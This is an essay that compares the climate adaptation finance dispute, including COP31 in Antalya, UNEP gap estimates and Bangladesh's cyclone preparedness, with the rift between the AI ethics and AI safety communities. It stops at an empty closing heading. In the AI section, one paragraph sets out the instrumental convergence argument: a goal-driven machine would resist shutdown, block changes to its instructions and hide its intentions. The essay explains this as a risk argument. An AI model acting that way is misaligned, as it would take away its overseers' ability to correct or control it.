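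Article 9.4 of the Paris Agreement says that finance for developing countries should aim for a balance between adaptation and mitigation, and that adaptation needs public money and grants. It needs them because a flood barrier usually has no customers, whereas a wind farm can repay a loan by selling electricity. But "should aim" is weaker than a duty, and the article does not define "balance", which could mean equal amounts of money or amounts in proportion to what each task costs.

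Rich countries had already promised to raise $100 billion a year for mitigation and adaptation together, with no fixed share for either. In Glasgow in 2021, governments set a goal for adaptation alone. They urged rich countries to at least double their adaptation finance from its 2019 level by 2025, which meant about $40 billion a year.

The global goal on adaptation still had no measure of progress. In Dubai in 2023, governments adopted the UAE Framework for Global Climate Resilience, which has eleven targets. Seven cover subjects such as water, food, health and infrastructure, and four cover the stages of adaptation, from assessing risks to checking results. In Belém, Brazil, in 2025, ten years after setting the goal, governments adopted 59 indicators for these targets, which countries may test over two years if they wish. This took so long partly because adaptation has no common unit.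 Indicators also have political consequences, because a government that can measure how far a poor country has fallen behind can also estimate what it would cost to catch up.

Governments at the Belém conference also called for efforts to triple adaptation finance by 2035, but they did not settle the baseline. Tripling the Glasgow goal of $40 billion would make the target $120 billion a year. The target could be much lower if the baseline is what rich countries provided in some earlier year. For example, a baseline of $25 billion would give a target of $75 billion.

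### Antalya

This question was still open when governments met in Antalya in November 2026. The African Group tried and failed to get the tripling of adaptation finance its own place on the agenda, according to Mutsila (2026) in *SA’s triple adaptation fails to make COP31 agenda*. The argument moved to the talks on the global goal, which Hong (2026) covered in *Parties clash over adaptation finance* for Third World Network, an advocacy organisation based in Malaysia. Developed countries proposed an option with no text on adaptation finance. The G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, objected that nobody could plan against "a goal without a baseline, a trajectory and a means of tracking".

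The African Group's proposals show how much such a goal can leave undecided. The group wanted governments to consider which year to count from, whether to include private investment that public money had attracted, and how to compare loans, which must be repaid, with grants. It also wanted a rule against counting the same money twice when it passes through a development bank. Each choice changes how much rich countries owe, even if the goal is still to "triple" funding. The island states added that even $120 billion would fall short of what developing countries needed.

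Before the conference ended, Eco-Business' *COP31 draft retains adaptation finance pledge* reported that a revised draft of the overall political agreement kept the promise on adaptation finance but dropped the $120 billion figure. The agreement, the proposed Antalya Pact, then collapsed over fossil fuels. At the 2023 conference in Dubai, which also adopted the adaptation framework, governments had agreed to transition away from fossil fuels. In Belém they could not agree on a plan, or "roadmap", for doing so, and Brazil took the roadmap forward as a voluntary initiative. The final draft in Antalya did not mention the transition.

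The European Union and the United Kingdom said they rejected the draft because it was too weak. The British government said the text "moves us backwards on the science" (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *UK Government position on COP31 Outcome*, 2026). Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, also called it a step backwards (The Brussels Times, *EU rejects COP31 decision, citing failure to address science and fossil fuels*, 2026). Panama and several small island states took the same position. *COP31 climate change conference* (European Parliament Research, 2026) reports that more than 130 parties refused the text, and that Russia and a group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia had blocked any language on fossil fuels.

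Chatterjee and Kung (2026) give a different account in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, also for Third World Network. They say the EU threatened to walk out unless the text referred to the transition, and pressured at least one developing country to agree. They also say many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weaknesses on finance. According to them, the EU claimed that 130 countries supported the roadmap, a figure they dispute. By their count, groups with more than 100 developing countries did not support including it.

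The convention has 198 parties, so at least thirty would have to appear in both counts. That is possible, because negotiating groups take positions that some members reject, and a country can dislike a weak text without wanting the roadmap in it. Neither account is neutral, since one comes from the research service of the EU's own parliament and the other relies heavily on unnamed sources and favors the developing-country blocs. Sources in the Turkish presidency gave Hürriyet Daily News a third version, in which Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions and the EU then objected to provisions on trade.

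All sides agree that the EU refused the final text and that the text left out the transition, but they disagree about who should have given way. The conference decides by consensus, so either side could have blocked an agreement, and the dates and drafts alone aren't enough to determine which side was being unreasonable.

Some work on adaptation continued after the collapse. Governments adopted decisions on national adaptation plans and on the global goal, and set up a technical task force to improve the Belém indicators. They also arranged for the Adaptation Fund to leave the Kyoto Protocol and serve only the Paris Agreement, with developing countries keeping a majority on its board. But Carbon Brief reported that the proposed $120 billion target remained undecided.

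### The objection that faded

No one in these accounts argued that helping countries adapt would weaken the effort to cut emissions. An early draft of the pact, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), urged every government to include adaptation in its national plans. It also linked shortfalls in rich countries' mitigation to rising adaptation costs. The moral objection that Gore made in 1992 had largely disappeared from the negotiations.

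The dispute over who should pay for adaptation remained unresolved. Ford and colleagues note that rich countries had worried since the early years of the convention that discussing adaptation meant accepting responsibility for climate change. That concern does not depend on whether people think adaptation distracts from mitigation. Gore could change his mind without spending anything, but a government that accepts a baseline of $40 billion takes on a larger bill. Mitigation and adaptation also still compete in one practical way, because negotiators put both into a single package. In Antalya, a text that included promises on adaptation failed because of a disagreement about fossil fuels.

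Pielke's 2008 prediction about funding was therefore right, though his reason for it was perhaps wrong. He thought adaptation would be better funded if governments treated it as part of development. But development aid is now falling too. Hong reports that the latest round of contributions to the GEF was 27 per cent smaller than the previous one and the lowest in sixteen years. Some developed countries also announced they would halve their contributions to the Green Climate Fund, which supports both mitigation and adaptation.

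At COP31 in Antalya, new pledges to the Adaptation Fund totaled $50.2 million, more than half of it from Spain, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31’s Adaptation Fund receives lackluster support from wealthy nations*. The United States, Canada, France, Italy, Australia and the United Kingdom pledged nothing, though the United Kingdom promised on the last day to work with other countries on clarifying the baseline for adaptation finance.

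## What the late start on adaptation cost

The yearly *Adaptation Gap Report* from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares what developing countries need for adaptation with what they receive. The 2026 edition, published days before the Antalya conference, put the need at about $305 billion a year by 2035. Rich countries provided between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion of public money in 2024, only about $1 billion more than the year before, according to Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026). That is roughly a tenth of the 2035 need.

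Most of the shortfall of roughly $275 billion probably has causes other than the two decades of distrust.

### What the gap measures

The tripling that governments called for in Belém would bring in $85 billion to $120 billion a year, depending on the baseline. Global Issues reports that this would cover 20 to 29 per cent of the need. UNEP allows for inflation in these percentages. Without it, $120 billion would cover 39 per cent of the $305 billion needed. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, work that costs $305 billion now will cost more than $400 billion in 2035, and a pledge of $120 billion will cover less of it. EconoTimes' *UNEP Says Tripled Adaptation Finance Could Cover 20%-29% of Developing Countries’ Needs* (2026) gives a higher range, 49 to 84 per cent, for the least developed countries and small island states.

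UNEP has estimated adaptation needs in two ways. The first models costs sector by sector. For river floods, modellers estimate the damage in a warmer climate, choose a level of protection, and add up the cost of building and maintaining dikes. The second takes the costs that governments list in their own climate plans and scales them up to cover countries that list none. For the 2025 edition, the models gave $310 billion a year and the plans gave $365 billion, according to Carbon Brief's *Five charts which explain the ‘gap’ in finance for climate adaptation* (2025).

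Both results depend on choices that science can't settle. Governments have never agreed how safe people should be, so modellers have to pick a goal. For rivers, the goal could be to keep defences at their present standard, to keep flood damage constant as a share of the economy, or to keep it constant in dollars, which costs the most. UNEP's *Adaptation Finance Gap Update 2023* used the second goal and estimated $54 billion a year for developing countries. A 2010 World Bank study had extrapolated from the costs of a few past projects and estimated $12 billion in the same prices. For coasts, UNEP's main model gave $56 billion a year and a second model about $20 billion.

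The estimate also rises if it includes protection that a country should already have had against ordinary storms. Pielke illustrated the same problem with his example of a brighter sun.

Different editions of the report are therefore hard to compare. In 2023, UNEP gave a range of $215 billion to $387 billion a year for the current decade. It said its estimates were higher than those of earlier studies after a major update that covered more sectors and risks, and worse expected effects. The 2025 edition moved the target year to 2035 and used more recent prices. A fall from $310 billion to $305 billion a year later is far too small to mean that the world became safer.

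The word "gap" can also mislead, because UNEP subtracts only international public finance from the total. The gap therefore includes measures that developing countries pay for themselves. But the $305 billion leaves out what private firms need to protect themselves, which could double the figure.

### Cyclones in Bangladesh

Bangladesh began preparing for cyclones long before climate negotiators took an interest in adaptation. Cyclone Bhola killed about 300,000 people in 1970, according to PreventionWeb's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015*. *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh*, by Haque, Hashizume and colleagues, gives a toll of 500,000. The country had just 44 cyclone shelters at the time, according to CREWS, an international early-warning initiative.

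The Red Crescent started a Cyclone Preparedness Programme the same year. When the meteorological department issues a warning, the programme relays it to coastal volunteers, who spread it with megaphones and help people reach shelter. By the time Haque and colleagues described the system, it had more than 20,000 volunteers. The country also had about 4,000 kilometres of coastal embankments and had replanted some 1,200 square kilometres of mangrove forest, which weakens storm surges.

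The number of shelters also grew, and the government began building another 2,000 after Cyclone Sidr in 2007. When Cyclone Remal struck in 2024, more than 807,000 people moved to over 9,500 evacuation shelters, according to ACAPS's *Impact of Tropical Cyclone Remal* (2024). Context's *Counting cyclone losses, Bangladeshis call for more climate action* cited early reports of at least 16 deaths across India and Bangladesh.

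| Cyclone | Deaths | Shelters |
|---|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | 300,000 to 500,000 | 44 |
| Gorky, 1991 | about 139,000 | two in five usable, because of flooding |
| Sidr, 2007 | 4,234 | about 1,500, for up to 5,000 people each |
| Remal, 2024 | at least 16, including India | more than 9,500 in use |

We can learn little from Remal alone, because it was a much weaker storm than Bhola. Its winds reached about 120 kilometres an hour, according to ReliefWeb's *Tropical Cyclone Remal* (2024), while ICCCAD's *50 years of cyclone preparedness* gives 222 for Bhola. The 2024 shelter count may also include smaller buildings than the earlier one. Gorky and Sidr are a better comparison because their winds were similar. Sidr killed about a thirtieth as many people as Gorky, but the storms also differed in how long the surge lasted and in where and when they came ashore, which probably explains part of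 the gap in deaths.

Better schooling, health care and sanitation also helped, according to PreventionWeb, as did a fall in poverty. People in brick or concrete houses generally survive cyclones, and households with radios have had lower death rates. CREWS reports that many women have become volunteers, and that Cyclone Amphan killed about as many men as women in 2020, whereas earlier disasters had killed more women. Haque and colleagues thought that shelters, embankments and awareness campaigns had saved millions of lives, but acknowledged that nobody had measured the precise effect of any of them.

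The best evidence that preparation mattered comes from neighbouring Myanmar. Cyclone Nargis struck there in May 2008, six months after Sidr, and more than 140,000 people died or went missing. Forecasters abroad had warned of the storm several days ahead, but the warning reached few of the people in danger. The authorities had planned little and were slow to evacuate anyone.

The case supports critics of the taboo in one respect, since cheap measures saved a great many lives without waiting for precise climate forecasts. It is weaker evidence that the taboo caused deaths. Bangladesh built its system as disaster preparedness, and climate advocates who distrusted adaptation did not stop it. Myanmar's failure had more to do with its own government than with climate policy. Preparation also protected lives better than livelihoods. Remal caused heavy losses for about 350,000 shrimp-farming families,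 though many of their members had presumably reached safety.

### What adaptation returns

An October 2026 report from the Asian Development Bank estimated the returns on coastal protection in 30 Asian and Pacific economies. According to Xinhua's *ADB report calls for action as Asia-Pacific coasts face mounting flood risks* (2026), the bank projected flood damage without further adaptation, then estimated the cost of keeping damage near its present level of about $27 billion a year. Without new defences, yearly damage would reach $172 billion to $199 billion by 2050 and $520 billion to $739 billion by 2100. Defences costing $9 billion to $19 billion a year would avoid $178 billion to $360 billion of that damage, a return of almost twenty to one.

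The avoided damage is larger than the entire increase expected by 2050, so the estimate must include the much greater floods of later decades. The ratio therefore depends heavily on how much weight a planner gives to damage late in the century. Coastal defences around crowded cities are also among the best investments in adaptation, because one wall protects so much property. *Climate adaptation could need $1.2 trillion a year by 2050* (Johansson et al., 2026), which reports on research by the consultancy McKinsey, gives a broader and lower estimate, a return on adaptation of three to one.

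Even three to one is a good return. If adaptation pays that well, distrust among climate advocates is unlikely to be the only reason so little of it happens.

### How much of the gap the dispute caused

Even without the taboo, donors would have a reason to neglect adaptation, because its benefits stay mostly in the country that receives the money. If this was what held donors back, adaptation's share of the money should have stayed low after governments stopped objecting to it, and it did. Governments gave adaptation the same priority as mitigation in Cancun in 2010, yet it received 26 per cent of international climate finance from 2011 to 2020, according to Carbon Brief. The taboo may still have had a delayed effect, because rules and habits from the 1990s could have lasted longer than the beliefs behind them.

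Adaptation also earns little revenue. Watkiss and Butera, in *The Adaptation Finance Gap, the New Collective Quantified Goal on Climate Finance*, estimate that private investors could realistically pay for 15 to 20 per cent of the adaptation priorities in developing countries' plans, or about $50 billion a year. They currently provide about $5 billion. Most of the other priorities are public goods, such as flood defences and warning systems, which protect people whether or not they pay. Even so, loans and other debt made up 58 per cent of international adaptation finance in 2022 and 2023.

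Mitigation is short of money too, so the taboo probably didn't simply move money to it from adaptation. Rich countries have promised to lead in raising at least $300 billion a year by 2035 for both purposes in developing countries, but adaptation alone could use all of it. The shortage looks more like a general reluctance to pay than a preference for one kind of climate policy.

Falling aid explains less. Foreign aid fell by 9 per cent in 2024, and UNEP expected cuts announced in 2025 to reduce it by another 9 to 17 per cent. These cuts threaten the new targets, but they came too late to explain why adaptation had so little money in 2005. Adaptation finance also rose slightly in 2024, even though total aid fell.

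As a rough estimate, suppose the dispute was the only reason that adaptation received 26 per cent of climate finance instead of half. An equal split would almost double today's adaptation finance, from about $30 billion to about $58 billion a year, and the extra $28 billion would close a tenth of the gap. This probably overstates the dispute's effect on current spending, because it attributes none of the difference to the other explanations.

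The calculation does not estimate what earlier spending would have achieved. Countries might need less money today if they had built defences and trained engineers in the 1990s. No country had a national adaptation policy until 2002, and governments adopted such policies much faster between 2011 and 2021. That timing is consistent with the dispute having delayed adaptation, plausibly through the 1995 decision to pay for studies first. But poor countries also lacked the money and trained staff to plan. Of the 25 countries that still had no national plan in August 2025, 21 had started work on one, many of them long before.

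A fair estimate would compare actual spending with what the same donors, with the same budgets and the same view of their own interests, would have spent had they not distrusted adaptation. Researchers could approximate this by comparing donor countries where environmental groups opposed adaptation with similar countries where they did not. They could also find out what later happened to the towns whose projects the Global Environment Facility turned down because the benefits were local. UNEP's estimates measure the shortfall without assigning it to causes. The evidence here suggests that the dispute delayed adaptation by some years in the 1990s but accounts for only a small part of the present shortfall.

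### Distrust and missing research

Some of the harm, such as distrust, is hard to express in dollars. Poor countries had heard since 1992 that help with adaptation would come, but the help was small and late. When UNEP published the 2025 adaptation gap, the UN Secretary-General called it "a failure of global solidarity" (Guterres, in *Secretary-General's message on the release of the Adaptation Gap Report*). Disagreements over what counts as help also feed the distrust. Many developing countries wanted to exclude market-rate loans from climate finance because repayments and interest flow back to the lenders. In 2023, such loans for adaptation exceeded cheaper ones for the first time.

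It is unclear how much of this distrust comes from the old taboo. Rich countries' reluctance to accept responsibility for warming would have caused quarrels about money anyway. But the taboo gave rich countries a respectable reason to put off discussing it, and developing countries had to spend years arguing that adaptation belonged in climate policy before they could argue about amounts.

Research also started late, and the effects of the neglect that Kates described in 1997 were still visible 25 years later. UNEP noted in 2023 that the IPCC's 2022 review of the worldwide cost of adaptation for developing countries had found only one new global study besides UNEP's own work. Researchers had published many more studies of the damage that warming would do. UNEP also found very little research on the cost of changing a way of life altogether, for example by moving a town, or on how the limits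 of adaptation affect its cost.

Governments still report more about dangers than about what they have done. In the national reports that UNEP examined in 2025, only 15 per cent of the passages on climate effects and adaptation described actions, and 7 per cent described results. This is partly because adaptation has no common unit of measurement. Earlier research could have given planners better evidence on which measures work, though it would not have solved the measurement problem.

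### Adaptation as a reason for delay

People who distrusted adaptation feared that governments would use it to put off emissions cuts. After 2001, the Bush administration's research plan and the Delhi declaration showed signs of this, and during the Bali talks opponents of a new emissions treaty argued for adaptation instead.

These cases show that adaptation was useful to people who did not want to cut emissions, but they are weaker evidence that it delayed the cuts. President Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol two years before the research plan appeared, and he could have done so without mentioning adaptation. In Bali, governments put both mitigation and adaptation on the agenda, ignoring the advice to choose between them. To show that adaptation caused a delay, a historian would need to find a government that was ready to cut emissions but changed its mind because adapting seemed easier.

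If talk of adaptation did delay emissions cuts, however, the harm could be very large. UNEP found that the cost of adapting before 2030 hardly depends on how much the world emits, because most of the warming by then was already unavoidable. By 2050 coastal protection costs more if emissions are high, and after that the cost climbs quickly as the sea rises faster. Late adaptation thus hurts people who already live with floods and storms, while late mitigation mainly hurts people in the second half of the century. Some of them will live in places that no sea wall can protect, which is why LSE's *Adaptation does not keep pace with increasing climate impacts* calls strong emissions cuts indispensable to keeping adaptation feasible.

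## How the AI ethics and AI safety camps came apart

Climate negotiators argued about adaptation within a single treaty, whereas the two AI communities grew up separately, and even well-informed outsiders did not always know that there were two. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert, took a year's leave from his university in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Until a few months earlier, he had thought that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing. In a talk that November, he said he had learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls the remark exaggerated but admits that it is truer than one might wish.

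### Separate beginnings

AI ethics grew out of research on biased algorithms, critical theory, and the social study of science and technology. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces AI safety to mid-twentieth-century questions about how to control machines. In 1966 the mathematician Irving Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The idea reached a wide public about fifty years later. In a column on the divide, Baum (2016) credits this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and to warnings from celebrities such as Bill Gates and Elon Musk.

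Many safety researchers came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide where money and effort do the most good, or from its offshoot longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Some of their funding came from the technology industry. The Musk Foundation gave about $4.2 million in 2021 to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, and was its largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Several leading ethics researchers worked at large technology companies. Kate Crawford was at Microsoft, and Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led research on ethical AI at Google.

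Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of the AI industry, argued in *Talking about a ‘schism’ is ahistorical* (2023) that "schism" was the wrong word because the two groups had never been one. Their separate disciplines and donors support her point, which means that nobody can end the conflict by restoring an earlier unity. The word better fits a few individuals, such as the philosopher Émile Torres, who spent years in the longtermist movement before becoming one of its best-known critics.

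For a time the two groups could mostly ignore each other. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 conversation with Torres, Gebru recalled that people in her field used to laugh at Musk's warnings and could avoid those who shared his fears. She said this changed when those people began to fund and build the most important AI systems, and gave the example of Anthropic, an AI company that had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists. She felt they were now preventing her from doing her job.

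### Early dismissals

The first public exchanges were short and mostly scornful. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher, said he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody had yet set foot. In 2016 Crawford wrote in the *New York Times* that fears of superintelligence were "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

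These are different objections. Ng doubted that anyone could do useful work on the problem so early. Crawford objected that focusing on it was a distraction, which could be true even if useful work were possible.

In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that most experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and feasible it was to start work on the problem immediately. The survey could not settle that, because a distant danger can still require early work if the preparations take long enough.

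Some arguments from the safety side were just as likely to end a conversation. Gebru remembered someone telling her, more than ten years earlier, that even a minute chance of a superintelligence killing everyone outweighed all other concerns because so many people would live in the future. She thought the argument ridiculous. On this reasoning, if the future could hold a million billion people, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save a million lives on average. Hardly any present harm can match that number, however weak the evidence for the one-in-a-billion reduction.

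### Gebru leaves Google

In 2020 Gebru was co-leading Google's ethical AI team. She wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, with Bender, Mitchell and others. The paper warned about the models' financial and environmental costs and their tendency to promote racism, according to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026). Gebru lost her job after refusing a demand to take her name off the paper. TIME reported that she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

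For many people in AI ethics, the episode showed what happens to employees who criticise a company's current products. Bristow and colleagues list a common grievance that companies have punished researchers for raising present harms and now invest in, or at least claim to support, work on existential risk. Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed in *AI safety on whose terms?* that major companies were reportedly spending heavily on AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), outside the industry.

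The dismissal also worried some people concerned with AI safety. If Google would not tolerate criticism about racism, which the public understands, it seemed unlikely to listen to warnings about losing control of AI, which sound stranger. Both camps therefore had a reason to want employees protected when they criticise their employers. This shared interest did not unite them, and three years later they were arguing in public.

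### The letters of 2023

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on AI laboratories to "pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. The institute cited *Stochastic Parrots* in support. Mitchell said that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 and that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

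Gebru, Bender and two colleagues replied within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that distinguish synthetic images and text from real ones, but objected to its talk of "powerful digital minds". They argued that people who think of a chatbot as a mind will trust it too readily and hold the machine responsible instead of the company that built it. The harms they wanted addressed were the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without permission, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do, and for a say for people whom AI already affects, such as migrants who face automated border controls.

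The statement is unfair to the letter in one respect, because it praises the institute's proposal for watermarks and then accuses the institute of addressing none of the ongoing harms, including synthetic media. A pause would also have restrained the companies that the four authors criticised. Much of the disagreement was about why to restrain them and who should decide.

In their reply, they also objected to the idea that society must "adapt" to the disruption AI will cause, because they thought it treated the companies' plans as inevitable. Many climate advocates had similarly disliked the word because it suggested resignation.

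In May a second group of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two companies building the most advanced systems.

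*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if the executives thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments. A signatory could reply, as Dafoe and Russell had to Etzioni, that the danger was further off. But that raises the question of why extinction should rank beside a pandemic that was still going on.

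In June, the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* took the critics' side. It argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that this portrayal let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, told the journal that the industry's letters were drawing boundaries around "who counts as an expert".

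### The case for putting present harms first

The ethics camp begins its case with evidence of harm to people whom investigators can find, such as an applicant rejected by a biased system or a worker traumatised by filtering violent material. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that safety researchers have not explained how AI would cause extinction, and that they assign probabilities to catastrophes without data. The ethics camp also argues that regulators, funders and students have limited attention, so any time a minister gives to a speculative danger is taken from people with documented complaints.

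The argument about commercial advantage is harder to answer. A warning that a product could end the world also advertises the product's power. It makes the product's builders look like the natural experts on controlling it, and it directs new rules towards future systems instead of those already on sale. Critics made this case in Scientific American against the voluntary promises that AI companies gave President Joe Biden in 2023, calling the promises toothless. Companies could benefit from talk of extinction even if the danger were real and every signatory were sincere.

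Gebru and Torres added a charge about ideology in a 2024 paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance or go beyond the human body, and that the other six movements share members, donors and hopes with it. All seven imagine either paradise or doom through artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task. Billionaires sympathetic to these movements have given them tens of billions of dollars, and Gebru and Torres argue that this money helped start the race to build AGI.

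DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* claims that discriminatory attitudes from the eugenics movement remain widespread among people building AGI, and that the language of "safety" helps them avoid accountability.

This history is more relevant to whether the public should trust a small group of donors and companies to manage the danger for everyone than to whether the danger is real. The chance of losing control of a machine does not depend on who first worried about it. The history also encourages guilt by association. People of Color in Tech (2023) reported that when Bengio began to write about "rogue AI" in May 2023, Gebru tweeted that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle and noted that he cited Bostrom.

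The same paper contains an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. Engineers test a bridge or a medicine against a defined use. A system intended for every task has no defined use, so nobody can say which tests it must pass before it is safe to sell. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend building systems with a limited, well-described purpose. Many safety researchers could accept that recommendation without agreeing with the paper's claims about eugenics.

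### The case for preparing for catastrophe

Häggström sets out the basic argument for AI safety. A machine could far exceed people in the skills needed to gain power, because evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error and is unlikely to have found the best design. Such a machine may arrive soon. The most ambitious forecast of 2020 put the median date about three decades away, but by 2024 estimates were often below ten years, especially among people close to the leading laboratories. Finally, unless its developers take great care, the machine may have goals that conflict with human welfare.

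Two ideas support the last step. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, so a brilliant machine need not have decent aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate goals help with nearly every final goal. A machine whose only goal is to make paper clips will make more of them if it keeps running, gathers resources and stops people from changing its instructions. So it would have a reason to resist being switched off, and to hide its intentions until it was strong enough to succeed. Häggström acknowledges that nobody has proved this, but thinks the arguments are good enough that ignoring them would be foolish.

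Price and Connelly (2023), who had both led Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied to the *Nature* editorial with *Nature and the Machines*. They argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow the same reasoning when they test many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home one patient with a serious heart problem is much worse.

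Price and Connelly's main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure no more than once in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the real risk at about one in 100. *Challenger* carried seven people, but Price and Connelly were considering a technology that might kill eight billion. They suggested the rate in commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a rough upper limit on acceptable risk.

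No one can measure the risk of extinction from AI with anything like that precision. The comparison is a good reason not to dismiss the danger in an editorial, which is how they used it, but a government cannot use it to decide how to divide money between that danger and biased hiring software. They also thought it absurd to assume that people could worry about only one of the two.

Safety advocates can also argue that the victims of a future catastrophe are more neglected. A rejected job applicant can complain, sue or vote, and has organisations to turn to, while those future victims don't yet know who they are. Ethics researchers would answer that advocates don't necessarily have money or influence, and Bristow and colleagues report that many ethics researchers struggled for years to get either. Bristow and colleagues also describe the safety camp's fear that dealing only with today's algorithms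 is like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Environmentalists had similarly compared adaptation to putting out a fire on the *Titanic*.

### Who accuses whom

Häggström found that calls for the other side to keep quiet came overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp, though he had expected both camps to accuse each other of distraction about equally often. The safety researchers he spoke to objected to demands that they stop talking about extinction, but hardly ever to ethics work itself.

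Häggström places himself mainly on the safety side, and he did not count statements systematically. A group that already has ministers' attention has less need to ask others to be quiet. Safety advocates have also been dismissive in other ways, such as by describing concern about bias as a "pet issue" or a fight over status. The imbalance Häggström noticed is probably real for explicit claims that the other side's concerns are a distraction, but it does not show that one side has treated the other with more respect.

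Häggström's best example of unfair treatment is a quotation from Hinton. In 2023 Hinton said he believed machines replacing humans as the dominant intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that these were happening now and needed urgent attention. Häggström found that Gebru and Torres had left out the last fourteen words, which contained this qualification. The omission makes Hinton appear to dismiss bias and discrimination, when he was only ranking them as the less serious threat.

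Häggström then makes a mistake similar to the one he criticises. Because he finds ethicists' arguments against existential risk weak, he looks for psychological explanations of their views. He suggests that they have joked about *Terminator* films so often that they came to believe their own jokes, or that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups find it hard to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone. He acknowledges that this is speculation. Like the argument about eugenics, his account explains why people might hold a belief without testing whether the belief is true.

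AI accelerationists, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, form a third group, which thinks the main danger is that excessive caution will slow progress. Häggström regards ethics and safety as natural allies against them. Torres instead groups safety with accelerationism, arguing that both want a future of digital minds and space colonies and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Häggström used to find this absurd, but he concedes that the heads of the three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement and kept racing. Calls to slow AI down were also more or less taboo until about 2022 among safety researchers, who feared looking like Luddites. The ethics camp's suspicion of them therefore had some basis, although by 2023 many safety researchers were publicly asking for a pause that accelerationists opposed.

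### Four differences behind two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions help show where the two camps disagree. Suppose a city's police connect their street cameras to a face-recognition system. This is a near-term issue in terms of capability, because existing software is enough. Its effects are spread over a longer period. A false match can jail an innocent person the same evening, and constant surveillance may change what people expect of privacy for decades.

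Certainty varies in the same way. Researchers can count false matches and check whether they happen more often to people with darker skin, but nobody can reliably predict how a generation used to cameras will feel about joining a protest. The effects also differ in severity. A wrongful arrest harms one person and their family, while a government that could identify every opponent might keep power indefinitely, and a permanent loss of political freedom comes close to the definition of existential risk.

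The cameras are thus near-term in capability but may be long-term in every other respect. Their lasting effects may go unstudied, both by researchers who classify the cameras as "near-term" and by those who work only on "long-term" AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone focused their own work on the later consequences of current or slightly more advanced systems because they thought others had neglected them.

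They also distinguish disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Two people might agree on the probability of a catastrophe, yet one may feel a special duty to people alive today, or to those who are worst off, and choose to work on discrimination. Bristow and colleagues trace the split partly to disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is, but they also find a difference in values. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's welfare equally, while ethics researchers tend to give priority to people who carry the heaviest burdens. Better evidence about AI could therefore narrow the split, but the difference in values would remain.

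### Positions since 2024

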